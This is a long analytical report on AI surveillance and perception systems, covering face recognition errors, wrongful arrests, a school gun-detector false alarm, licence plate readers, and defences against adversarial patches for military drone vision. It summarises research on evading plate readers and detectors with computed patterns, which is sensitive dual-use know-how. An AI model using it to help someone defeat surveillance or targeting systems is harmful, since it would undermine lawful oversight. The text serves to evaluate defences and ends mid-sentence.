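Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a camera and ten of them are on the watchlist. The system finds 90% of the listed people and wrongly matches one in 10,000 of the others:

$$10 \times 0.90 = 9 \text{ correct alerts}, \qquad 99{,}990 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \approx 10 \text{ false alerts}$$

Slightly more than half of the 19 alerts are wrong. If evasion halves the rate at which the system finds listed people, it finds an average of 4.5 of the ten listed people. There are still ten false alerts, so about two in three alerts are wrong. An unlisted passer-by is no more likely to trigger an alert than before, but officers have less reason to trust each alert.

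The police might not notice the change for some time, because they don't know how many listed people walked past. If the normal average is nine correct alerts a day, chance alone would produce four or fewer on about one day in 18. A longer drop would be noticeable, but it could also mean wanted people were avoiding the area.

The Metropolitan Police's published figures are much better than those in the example. The force had ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, or about one per 300,000 faces. Live face recognition led to 962 arrests over the same year, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). If each arrest began with one correct alert, no more than about 1% of alerts were false. A British Transport Police pilot at London stations had a similar false alert rate, one in over 330,000 faces, but produced no correct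 alerts, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

| Per 100,000 faces | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 9 | 10 | 53% |
| Invented example with evasion | 4.5 | 10 | 69% |
| Met, year to September 2025 | About 32 or more | 0.3 | 1% or less |
| Met, if evasion halved the correct alerts | About 16 or more | 0.3 | 2% or less |
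| British Transport Police pilot | 0 | 0.3 | 100% |

The share of wrong alerts depends heavily on how many people on the watchlist pass the cameras, and the Met sends its cameras to high-crime areas. At the Met's rates, widespread evasion would hardly affect how far officers could trust an alert, and the harm would be missed arrests. It is impossible to tell from the pilot's figures whether the system missed people on the watchlist or none passed the cameras.

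A perfect record may be weak evidence of accuracy. Biometric Update reports that Sussex Police called their system 100% accurate after it scanned 180,000 faces and produced 61 alerts, all correct. At the Met's false alert rate, scanning that many faces would produce an average of 0.6 false alerts, so having none is unsurprising.

Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved Black people. The force considers this statistically insignificant because the sample is so small, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If 40% were, chance would produce eight or more out of ten only about 1% of the time, and if half were, about 5%. The make-up of the watchlist could also contribute to the disparity, because people are more likely to be mistaken for someone who resembles them.

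The Met says no false alert has ever led to an arrest, but the system can still cause trouble for innocent people. It wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife campaigner. He and the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the Met in court and lost in April 2026.

### Wrongful arrests

US police had wrongly arrested people after false face matches in 15 known cases by June 2026, according to *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) by the ACLU, a civil liberties group that represents some of those arrested. In September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, which works on police technology and law, put the number at 16 or more, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* (2026). The true number is probably higher. An ACLU lawyer says police sometimes deliberately avoid recording their use of AI, and people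 who never learn that police used a face search can't attribute their arrest to it. Calculating an error rate would require knowing the total number of searches.

Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody over bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. In spring 2025 a woman had used a fake US Army ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars, according to a WDAY News report in the AI Incident Database. Police in West Fargo ran the photograph on a fake ID through Clearview AI's software, which suggested Lipps, and passed the result to detectives in neighbouring Fargo. The detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with surveillance pictures, Fargo's police chief admitted in a CNN report carried by KION.

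A Fargo detective looked at Lipps's driving licence photograph and social media accounts, and wrote that she appeared to be the suspect. According to FindLaw, prosecutors applied for a warrant and a judge approved it. If Lipps's account is right, the detective, prosecutors and judge all relied on the same resemblance. In her lawsuit, described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, she says that no bank witness had identified her and no transaction linked her to the thefts. She also alleges that the detective failed to check travel and financial records placing her in Tennessee, and ignored a tattoo on her neck that the woman in the footage didn't have. West Fargo police reportedly reviewed the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it.

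Comparing photographs after a face recognition search is a weak check, because the software has already picked out people who look like the suspect. Suppose a database holds 10 million people, and one in a million looks enough like the suspect to convince a detective. The search could then turn up ten convincing candidates, of whom at most one is guilty. Evidence of where each candidate was on the day of the crime would rule out most of the innocent ones.

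Ratanpal (2026) reports for MPR News that Fargo police first said they had used the right safeguards, but their chief apologised the following week. The department's temporary rules, listed in Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026), restrict who may use face recognition, require a commander's approval and ban the use of other departments' software. The five rules do not require detectives to find independent evidence before seeking a warrant, a step Lipps says they skipped.

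Officers skipped similar checks elsewhere. Randal Reid spent six days in jail over purses stolen in Louisiana, where he had never been. Police identified him solely from a Clearview match, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. Robert Dillon spent a night in jail over a crime in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, a city he had never visited. He accuses police of concealing evidence that he couldn't have committed the crime. In Kentucky, prosecutors dropped cheque fraud charges against Alain Vizcay Osorio after he showed that he wasn't at the bank when someone presented the cheque, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

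Written policies didn't prevent these arrests. Osorio says his local police department treats matches only as leads, and *AI facial recognition technology under scrutiny in Florida lawsuit* describes a similar policy in Jacksonville Beach.

In Reno, Nevada, an officer arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's face recognition system matched him to a man the casino had banned. Killinger had a valid driving licence in his own name, but the officer suggested that an accomplice at the licensing agency might have helped him get it. A detective later watched footage of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger. Court records show that she was ordered not to write a report concluding that the arrest was wrongful, according to Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. The casino's security director put the system's false alert rate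 at around 10%, while a former guard put it closer to 50% and said that some people with 100% similarity scores looked nothing like the person on file.

US judges have ruled differently in such lawsuits. In November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's case against a detective proceed, ruling that an uncorroborated match can't justify an arrest. In 2025 a judge dismissed Porcha Woodruff's case, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025). Detroit police had relied on face recognition and other evidence when they arrested her for carjacking while she was eight months pregnant.

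### If someone caused the false match

The Lipps case comes closest to an induced error, because police searched with a picture from a fraudster's fake ID. There is no evidence that the fraudster wanted to incriminate Lipps or fool the software. But the case shows that a picture supplied by an offender can lead to the arrest of a stranger about 1,200 miles away, even if it contains no pattern computed to mislead the software.

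The victim of an ordinary false match is a more or less random lookalike, who may live far away and have a good alibi. Someone who caused a false match on purpose might choose a victim with a plausible link to the crime, so the checks that would have cleared Lipps might not clear that victim. Police would then need evidence that doesn't depend on appearance or opportunity, such as a payment record or stolen goods. They would also need to know where the searched picture came from, which Fargo's detectives got wrong.

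### A gun alarm at a school

On 20 October 2025, a weapon detector made by Omnilert flagged a student holding an empty bag of chips at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel and handcuffed him, according to Tsui and Sottile in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*.

According to a timeline the Banner published from the school system's account, the software sent its alert at 7:04 p.m., and trained staff had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the school's principal, who hadn't noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Officers arrived six minutes later. Body-camera footage shows them second-guessing the alert, according to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*.

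The human check led to the alert being cancelled in about two minutes, but that didn't stop the response. Fifteen people had received the alert. Maryland's inspector general for education found that someone who zoomed in on the picture on a phone could miss the cancellation message. The inspector general recommended that the school system review how many people get alerts and have them all use the same app.

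The system searches pictures from about 9,500 cameras and has produced thousands of alerts since 2023. Fewer than 1% required a call to the police, and staff normally dismiss the rest. Someone who deliberately caused false alarms could add to the staff's workload and might bring armed officers to the school. Repeated false alarms could also make staff quicker to dismiss an alert about a real gun.

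Investigators may struggle to recognise a deliberately induced false alarm, or to prove that someone caused it, when even the cause of an ordinary one is disputed. Omnilert blamed the way the bag was lit and other problems with the image, while the inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand.

The inspector general also found no racial bias, since the software analyzes moving objects and doesn't consider race. The student is Black, and his grandfather still believes race played a part. The software's design doesn't rule out bias, because a system that doesn't consider race can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others. A better test would compare false alarm rates between groups, and would have to include the decisions of the people who choose which alerts to pass on.

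### How a plate reader goes wrong

A plate reader uses a detector to find the plate in the picture. A second model reads the characters, and ordinary software looks for the resulting number on a list, such as a list of stolen cars. If the detector misses the plate, there is no number to look up. If the second model misreads it, the system usually raises no alert, because most wrong numbers aren't on the list.

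Sometimes a misread number matches one on the list. If 20,000 cars pass a reader in a day and it misreads 5% of them, it produces 1,000 wrong numbers. If one in 1,000 of those is on the list, police get one false alert a day. An officer can catch the error by comparing the car's number, make and colour with the list. But that check won't help if the number is right and the list is out of date.

Ordinary installation problems can make a license plate reader much less accurate. *Modelling and Optimisation of Resource Usage in an IoT Enabled Smart Campus* (2021) describes a camera that read only 42% of plates correctly, although the researchers expected 95% from the manufacturer's figures. The main cause was a slight viewing angle. Most errors affected only one of the six characters, so software could identify many of the misread plates by accepting near matches. But each plate number has 210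 others that differ by one character (6 positions × 35 other letters or digits), and some of those may belong to other people's cars.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, tested a printed pattern that surrounded a plate without covering it. They computed it for one car and one open-source plate reader, with full knowledge of the reader's models. Correct readings fell by 49% overall and by 60% in full sunlight. A second pattern made the reader produce a chosen wrong number in 14% of pictures. That number differed from the real one by only two characters, so imitating an unrelated plate would probably be harder.

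Both patterns worked poorly at night when the camera used a flash, because the plate reflected the light strongly. The first pattern even increased correct readings by 35%, apparently by helping the detector find the plate. The researchers left infrared cameras for later work and did not test commercial systems, so the results are weak evidence about the readers police use. But the project cost less than $100 and AI coding assistants wrote the code, which suggests that access to the reader's model may be a bigger obstacle than money or skill.

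The physical test compared the patterns with a bare plate rather than a plain border of the same size, so it didn't isolate the effect of the design. In a digital test, less carefully designed patterns allowed about twice as many correct readings, so the design did matter. Earlier results are harder to apply to roads because three of the six previous attacks that Kalidasu and Ganapathy review required changing the picture after the camera had taken it, which a driver can't do.

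Halving the number of correct plate readings can hide far fewer than half of a car's journeys if the car passes several cameras on each one. If a reader normally gets 80% of plates right, a 49% reduction leaves 41%. A car that passes five such cameras would still be read correctly at least once 93% of the time if the results are independent, and less often if the same sunlight or viewing angle defeats several cameras.

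### The law on altered plates

The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to offenses involving motor vehicles* (2025) made knowingly obscuring a licence plate a second-degree misdemeanour from 1 October 2025. It had been a noncriminal traffic infraction. The ban covers material placed "onto or around" a plate if it interferes with the ability to detect or record any detail, so it could apply to a pattern that leaves every character readable to a person.

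The statute also prohibits devices that hide, swap or obscure plates. Buying or possessing one is a second-degree misdemeanour, and making or selling one is a first-degree misdemeanour. Using one to help commit a crime, or to avoid arrest for it, is a third-degree felony.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that their pattern is legal in Texas because it doesn't cover any of the plate. This is their own reading of the Texas statute and of court rulings about plate frames. Even under Florida's broader wording, prosecutors might need to test a pattern to show that it interferes with cameras, and the result could depend on the lighting.

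A broad ban can also affect people who aren't trying to hide anything. Carscoops reports that license plate frames fitted by dealers are catching Florida drivers by surprise, although the new criminal penalty applies only to knowing violations.

### Evasion as protection from surveillance

People with different motives can use the same methods to evade face recognition. The Metropolitan Police credits live face recognition with about 2,500 arrests since the start of 2024. Those arrested include a convicted paedophile whom the system identified as he walked hand in hand with an eight-year-old girl. If he had avoided a match, officers might never have known he was there.

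Big Brother Watch objects to scanning people whom police have no reason to suspect, however accurate the system is. The Met first used live face recognition at a protest in 2026, during an anti-immigration march. Someone who isn't on the watchlist may still worry that a camera will link them to a political event, or that police will stop them by mistake. The Met says it destroys the biometric data almost immediately, though passers-by can't check this. If it does, an unlisted person may gain little from evading recognition.

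A covered face is also poor evidence that someone is wanted. Suppose that five of the ten listed people in the earlier example cover their faces, along with 1,000 others who do so for privacy, health or warmth. A person with a covered face is then about 50 times as likely to be on the watchlist as the average passer-by. But if police stopped everyone with a covered face, only about one in 200 of the people stopped would be on the list.

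Drivers have a weaker case for evasion than pedestrians, because they have a legal duty to display a readable plate, while pedestrians usually have no similar duty to show their faces. Plate numbers also help police and others trace a driver after a crash. But governments, businesses and residents' groups use plate readers, and someone hiding from a violent former partner may have good reason to fear a record of their journeys. Florida's basic offence makes no exception for that person, although the felony applies only when someone uses a device in connection with a crime.

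## Technical defences and what they guarantee

Developers can train a vision model to resist attacks, or add checks that catch its errors. Researchers have shown that most of these defences work against particular attacks, but not that they will work against new ones. Masking is the main exception because it can come with a mathematical proof, though the proof usually covers only a single patch of limited size. Masking is also much better developed for models that label whole pictures than for object detectors.

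### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss on pictures as they are. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could make within stated limits:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} J(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\Big]$$

As before, $x$ is the picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights and $J$ the loss. $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker can make, such as filling one small square with any colours. The inner part searches for the most harmful change $\delta$, and the outer part searches for weights that limit the harm. Suppose one set of weights gives an average loss of 0.1 on clean pictures and 2.0 on attacked ones, while another gives 0.3 and 0.8. Adversarial training favours the second set because it is more robust to attack, although ordinary training would favour the first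 for its lower loss on clean pictures.

Adversarial training also takes far more computing. If the software takes ten gradient steps to attack each picture, every training step needs about eleven times as much calculation. Much of the benefit disappears when developers store the model's weights as 8-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, according to Savva, Demirel and colleagues (2026) in *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems (GuardAI)*, an overview of an EU-funded project. This matters for drones because developers often compress models this way to fit small processors.

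Detectors are harder to train this way than classifiers. Computing a new patch at every training step is impractical because a patch can sit in so many places relative to each object, according to *IPG* (2025), a paper on generating patches for training. Developers can use a stock of ready-made patches instead, but the detector may still fail on a different pattern. The large gain reported earlier for handwritten digits may not hold for other attacks either, because the researchers tested that model on the kind of attack they had trained it on. Similarly, a model retrained against radar reflectors or striped paint may still fail against disguises that were not in its training.

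### Finding and covering patches

Another approach is to find the patch and blank it out before the detector runs. Some methods look for unusually sharp texture. Others use a second model trained to recognise patches, or a generative model that has learned what ordinary pictures look like.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared nine patch defences on pictures of people, using 94 patches and 11 detectors. Average precision was 30.7% without a defence and 76.5% with NutNet, the best method. PAD reached 76.1% but took about 30 seconds per picture. NutNet took about 71 milliseconds, or 14 pictures a second, roughly half the frame rate of ordinary video.

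These averages include some much weaker results. NutNet's lowest score was 55.8% and PAD's was 41.0%. One detector resisted the patches fairly well without a defence, and adding NutNet lowered its average precision from 65.1% to 63.7%, perhaps because NutNet covered useful parts of the picture. The method that located patches most accurately did not protect the detectors best, so a high score for finding patches is a poor reason to buy a defence.

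Patches that resemble ordinary images, such as a dog or a cartoon, were harder to defend against. Zheng and colleagues conclude that this was because they differed from the patches used to develop the defences, not because they lacked sharp texture, as researchers had generally thought. Training the defences on a wider variety of patches raised average precision by a mean of 15.09%. The team also photographed printed patches, but from no more than 9 m away, so the results may not apply to drones.

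A related method cleans the whole picture by adding random noise, then using a generative model to remove it step by step, which tends to remove the attacker's changes too. The standard version can need hundreds of steps. Savva and colleagues made it up to 60 times faster, and accuracy rose from 55.7% to 74.3% under attacks designed to defeat the cleaning. These figures are for a model that labels pictures, so they don't show how well the method would protect a drone's detector.

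### How masking can prove an answer

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change its answer. PatchCleanser, introduced in 2022, provides this guarantee for image classifiers by covering parts of the picture with blank squares, called masks. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies it to pictures of German road signs. In one version, the pictures are 32 pixels wide and the attacker can fill any square of 5 × 5 pixels, or 2.4% of the picture. The defence uses 36 masks of 9 × 9 pixels, arranged in a grid.

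The masks overlap enough that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. Along each side of the picture, they start at pixels 0, 5, 10 and so on. A patch on pixels 7 to 11, for example, lies inside the mask on pixels 5 to 13.

To certify a clean picture, testers run the classifier with every mask alone and every pair of masks, which takes

$$\frac{36 \times 37}{2} = 666 \text{ runs.}$$

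If all 666 answers are correct, no patch of the stated size can make the defence mislabel that picture. To see why, suppose an attacker adds a patch. The defence runs the classifier on the patched picture with each of the 36 masks alone. One mask covers the patch completely, so the classifier sees the same image as it would with that mask on the clean picture, and its answer must be correct. If all 36 answers agree, they are all correct.

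If the answers under different masks disagree, the defence checks each answer that differs from the most common one. It keeps the mask that produced the answer and adds each of the other masks in turn. The answer passes only if it stays the same every time. A wrong answer fails because one of the added masks covers the patch and restores the correct answer. A correct minority answer passes when the mask that produced it covers the patch, because the model then gives the same answer as it did on the clean picture with the same two masks. The defence returns a minority answer if one passes and the most common answer otherwise, so the result is correct in both cases.

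The proof holds whatever the patch's colours and however much the attacker knows, but only up to a certain patch size. A patch on pixels 9 to 14, one pixel wider than the limit, fits inside neither the mask on pixels 5 to 13 nor the one on pixels 10 to 18. Part of it may then remain visible in every masked picture, and the proof fails. The proof also assumes that everything outside the patch is unchanged, so it does not cover a second patch elsewhere, a fully painted truck or a false radio signal. Larger masks would protect against larger patches but hide more of the object.

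### Certified and ordinary accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model labels correctly and for which the proof holds. Saxena's team found that a normally trained model had a certified accuracy of only 4.8% on road signs, because one mask could hide the symbol in the middle. Without its digits, a 30 sign looks like an 80 sign. Training the model on masked pictures raised the figure to 60.0%. Military vehicles that differ in only one small part could pose the same problem.

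*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 types of object. It compares its own method, also called MRCert, with PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser.

| Method | Pictures | Patch, share of picture | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser, normal training | Road signs | 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
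| PatchCleanser, trained on masked pictures | Road signs | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |
| PatchCURE | ImageNet | 0.5% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| PatchCURE | ImageNet | 2.0% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | ImageNet | 2.0% | 81.3% | 39.5% |

A picture without a certificate may still be safe from most attacks. With computed patches added digitally to the road signs, the defended model was right 85.7% of the time, well above its certified 60.0%. But Saxena and colleagues computed those patches against the undefended model, so an attacker who accounted for the masks might do better. Even against such an attacker, the model's accuracy would not fall below the certified figure.

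*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) claims that one round of masking gives 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser, which uses two rounds. This claim needs checking. In the paper's tests, six of the masks cover any possible patch, and when the masked images get different labels, the defence returns a label that appears exactly six times. A patch that stays visible under the other masks might make a wrong label appear six times too. PatchCleanser's second round rules out this kind of error.

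All the figures in the table come from clean test pictures, but a deployed system may receive a picture that already has a patch. Zhou's team proved that if a patch has changed the model's answer, the older masking methods can't certify that picture even when they recover the right label, so the user has no assurance that the label is correct. MRCert, which uses up to four masks at once, certified 35.1% of successfully attacked ImageNet pictures with the smaller patch and 24.8% with the larger one. But it certifies fewer clean pictures than PatchCURE, and it still assumes that each picture contains at most one patch.

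A weaker guarantee is that the system will raise an alarm whenever a patch causes an error. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for providing this guarantee. It could suit a system with a human reviewer, although an image without a patch may trigger an alarm if the method masks something important.

### Guarantees for object detectors

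Certified defences for object detectors give weaker guarantees. *DetectorGuard* (2021) offered the first provable protection against patches that hide objects. It could certify only about 30% of objects in one standard dataset and 10% in another, even when the patch covered just 1% of the image and was far from the object.

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) improved on the earlier defence's certified results by about 10 to 40 percentage points. It draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the picture. For each line, it runs the detector twice, hiding first one side and then the other. If a line misses the patch, one of those runs hides the patch completely, and the detector may find the object from the part still visible. The defence then merges the resulting boxes with those from the full picture. With ten lines in each direction, this takes 41 runs per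 picture. Ordinary performance fell by only about 1%.

For a certified object, the system is guaranteed to report a box with the right class that covers at least a stated part of the object. The box could be much too small, which might be enough to alert an analyst but not to aim a weapon. The guarantee also applies only to patches that hide objects, so an opponent could still make the detector report objects that aren't there. The defence can run when the patch's size and shape are unknown, but testers have to specify both to prove the guarantee. Xiang and colleagues point out that no one can certify a system against an attack with unknown or unlimited powers.

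In a video frame of 1920 × 1080 pixels, a patch that covers 1% of the picture could be a square 144 pixels wide. At 5.6 cm per pixel, the ground resolution in the earlier roof-patch example, a 4.5 m car is only about 80 pixels long, so the patch could cover the whole car. Xiang's team excludes this case because no detector could find a completely hidden object. Masking is therefore more useful for a camera that sees a vehicle close up than for a drone whose detector has to find small vehicles in a wide scene.

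### Checks across scales and frames

Zhang and colleagues recommend multi-scale analysis against printed patches, which would enlarge and shrink each picture and use a separate model for each scale. If that needs too much computing, they suggest a single model that can recognise targets at the smallest possible size, which would force an opponent to make the pattern very large. They did not measure how much either approach would help.

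An attacker who expects several scales can search for a pattern that works at all of them, although it will probably be weaker at each one. Shrinking the picture can also make a small vehicle undetectable even without an attack. If a detection at any scale counts, four scales that each produce a false alarm in 1% of pictures could together produce false alarms in nearly 4%.

Checks over time look for physically implausible changes, such as a truck vanishing from an open road or the box around a person suddenly halving in height. They need little extra computing because the tracker already stores earlier positions. But a vehicle hidden from the first frame never gets a track, so nothing appears to vanish. A slow change can also look like ordinary movement. FlyTrap's umbrella patterns evaded checks of this kind.

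### Recognising unfamiliar input

A model can assign high confidence to its result for a picture unlike anything in its training data. Developers can add software that estimates how unfamiliar a picture is and sends doubtful cases to a person. Savva's team describes one method that makes several slightly altered copies of each picture and treats disagreement between the results as a warning. Another method, GUIDE, examines the model's internal signals and learns from increasingly noisy pictures when to report uncertainty.

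In tests on small pictures of everyday objects, house numbers and weeds, GUIDE accepted about 87% of familiar pictures, at most 8% of unfamiliar ones and at most 5% of adversarial ones. These are good results, but rejecting 13% of familiar pictures could create a lot of work for human reviewers. If a drone system had the same rates and received 10,000 familiar pictures and 50 unfamiliar ones of trucks in new paint, it would send reviewers about 1,300 of the familiar pictures and at least 46 of the truck pictures. Only about one in 29 of the pictures they reviewed would show a truck in new paint.

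If stripes make an object detector treat a truck as background, the detector draws no box around it, so the software has no confidence score to check. To catch the truck, the software would have to judge every part of the scene, including rubble, shadows and other harmless things missing from the training data. An attacker who knows about the check can also search for a pattern that fools the model but still looks familiar.

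### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion can help because a trick that works on one sensor may not work on another. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss a target 20% of the time, and the system reports the target if either sensor detects it. If their failures are independent, both miss it

$$0.20 \times 0.20 = 4\%$$

of the time. If they always fail on the same occasions, they both miss it 20% of the time and the second sensor adds nothing. Between those extremes, the chance of a joint miss is $0.04 + 0.16\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the failures. A correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, three times the independent figure. A shed roof, for example, can hide a truck from an ordinary camera and a thermal one at the same time.

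The rule for combining the sensors also matters. The next table assumes three independent sensors, each of which misses 20% of targets and gives a false alarm for 5% of other objects. The last column also assumes that the opponent has completely fooled one sensor.

| Report a target if | Targets missed | False alarms | Targets missed with one sensor fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sensor detects it | 0.8% | 14.3% | 4% |
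| At least two detect it | 10.4% | 0.7% | 36% |
| All three detect it | 48.8% | 0.01% | 100% |

No rule for combining sensors is best against both hiding and decoys. A majority vote keeps false alarms low, but it is much easier to hide from than a rule that accepts a detection from any single sensor. Under the second rule, however, a decoy has to fool only one sensor.

RAND's report considers a search for a valuable target using optical images, synthetic aperture radar and intercepted communications. Zhang's team sees fusing these sources as a strong defence because a printed patch would not fool the radar or the communications system. But some of the sources may be weak. In the team's tests on Mandarin recordings, software identified the speaker correctly 82% of the time. A computed attack reduced this to 70%, while simple signal changes that needed no knowledge of the model reduced it to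 as little as 32%. A target can also stop transmitting. The scenario assumes that at least one of the three sources detects the target, but the team did not build a combined system to test how often that would happen.

The report uses a fatal accident in Arizona in March 2018 as evidence on how to resolve conflicts between sensors. An Uber test car with a camera, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) hit and killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road. RAND says that two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path.

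Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and US accident investigators reported that this version would have prevented the collision. Zhang and colleagues recommend that military software similarly keep a list of objects in the scene and match each new detection to one of them by position, even if the sensors disagree about what it is. A disputed object then stays on the list until more evidence arrives or a person looks at it. The Uber case shows how badly designed fusion can fail, but since no one had tried to deceive the car, it doesn't show how well a good design would resist an opponent.

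Savva's team tested the effect of adding infrared to a colour camera on drone pictures of vehicles. Mean average precision rose from 39.9% to 53.3% on clean pictures. With random noise added, it fell to 16.2% for the colour detector and 20.9% for the combined system. Both lost about 60% of their original score, so infrared improved accuracy but did not reduce the proportion lost to noise. One possible reason is that infrared detections replaced overlapping colour detections, which does little for a vehicle that the colour detector has missed. Random noise is also a much weaker test than a pattern designed to fool both cameras.

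### Reserve models and scrambled inputs

RAND also tested a way to recover from the theft of a model. The owner divides the training data into several parts, trains a model on each, and uses one while keeping the rest in reserve. If an opponent steals the model in use, the owner replaces it with another, and the opponent no longer knows the exact weights of the model in use.

The reserve models were weaker because each had less data. Under a black-box attack, three models that were each trained on a third of the data were right only 10–12% of the time, compared with the 18% reported earlier for a model trained on all the data. That model fell to 8% when the attacker had its weights, so splitting the data is worthwhile only if the chance of theft is above roughly 70% and the owner notices the theft.

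The team also proposed scrambling every picture in a secret way before the model processes it, for example by shuffling its pixels. This made attacks much less effective but reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by 20%. Image models rely on patterns among neighbouring pixels, which shuffling breaks up. The defence works only while the scrambling rule stays secret, and a captured drone could reveal both the rule and the model.

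### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can look strong because researchers tested it with patches made for an undefended model. For example, a filter that removes areas with very sharp texture will stop many existing patches, but an attacker who knows about the filter can search for a smoother pattern by penalising sharp texture. Testers need to try this too, because otherwise they measure only how well the filter handles attackers who don't know about it.

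Some defences also make the attacker's search fail without removing the model's errors. If a cleaning step gives no usable gradient, the attacker can't use the usual method to work out how to change the colours, but can replace that step with a similar one that does have a gradient. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker can average over many of them. Savva's team tested its cleaning method against both techniques, which makes the 74.3% accuracy more credible than a result against ordinary attacks would be.

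Zheng's team found that attacks designed to defeat a specific defence could substantially bypass existing methods for detecting patches. Defences with complex or random components held up relatively well, as did those that relied on properties common to all patches. Certified defences resist such attacks within their stated limits, because the proof covers attackers who know everything about the defence.

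DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), which ran from 2019 to 2024, produced shared tools for testing defences. Its teams built Armory, a testbed for running different attacks and defences under the same conditions, and contributed to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of ready-made attacks and defences that IBM had started. They also released APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches in real scenes. Zheng and colleagues count 60 patches and 1,011 images in it, and criticise it for covering too few types of attack. The tools make tests easier to repeat and compare, but a library contains only attacks that someone has already written. Testing a new defence often requires a new attack aimed at its particular weakness. Designing one takes skill and time, and the defence's developers have little incentive to do it.

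## How militaries test and approve AI perception

An army that buys a vision system needs someone other than the system's developers to try to fool it. This is part of assurance, which is the testing, evidence and monitoring that justify relying on a system for a stated use. American, British and NATO rules call for robust AI, but there is little public evidence that anyone regularly tests fielded vision systems against deliberate manipulation.

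### From requirement to withdrawal

An army that wants software to find trucks in drone video first has to state the conditions in which the software should work, such as daylight, flying heights up to 100 m and ten types of truck. Unless the requirement also lists paint, nets and decoys, testers may find that these easily fool the software but have no grounds for rejecting it.

| Stage | What people do | What they can learn about manipulation |
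|---|---|---|
| Requirement | State the conditions, targets and likely opponents | Nothing yet, but the choice decides which attacks testers will try |
| Data checks | Trace where pictures and labels came from | Whether someone tampered crudely; a rare trigger may escape notice |
| Laboratory tests | Run known attacks, often with full access to the model | The worst those attacks can do to digital pictures |
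| Field trials | Fly the real equipment over real vehicles | Whether paint, decoys or patches work at real distances and in real light |
| Red team | Let skilled attackers look for their own way in | What an opponent could achieve with limited time and access |
| Approval | Weigh the evidence and set limits on use | Nothing new |
| Monitoring | Check samples of raw video against the model's output | Whether something is fooling the model in use |
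| Update or withdrawal | Retest the changed model or stop using it | Whether old tricks still work on the new version |

An attack that works in the laboratory may not work in the field, as RAND found with its printed patches. But even a field trial with one camera is weak evidence of how the attack would work against a camera with a longer lens.

An approving official adds no evidence that a system works, but can restrict its use to limit the damage if the existing evidence is wrong. For example, the official could allow a truck detector to alert analysts but not to guide a weapon, or approve it for only six months in one region.

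Monitoring has to include the raw video, because a missed truck does not appear in the model's output. If staff find 200 trucks in the video each week by eye, and the detector normally misses 10% of them, they should expect about 20 misses. A week with 30 or more would happen by chance only about once a year, so a count that high would justify an investigation. Staff would still have to work out whether the cause was an opponent, the weather or a new type of truck.

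Retraining can change weights throughout the model, so a fix for striped trucks may make it less accurate in other cases. Testers therefore need to repeat the old tests and add new ones. If the army keeps the previous version, it can switch back if an update fails.

### What a run of failed attacks proves

The calculation that gave an upper bound of 13.3% after 21 failed attacks with printed decals works for any number of independent trials. After $n$ failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound $p$ on the attack's success rate is

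$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Sixty failed attacks give an upper bound of 5%, and 300 give 1%. The true rate may be zero, but 60 trials are too few to rule out 4%. If one of the 60 attacks succeeds, the bound rises to about 7.7%.

The bound also depends on independent trials. Suppose that the 60 trials are six flights on each of ten days, and flights on the same day tend to go the same way because they share the same light and weather. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 60 flights provide about as much information as

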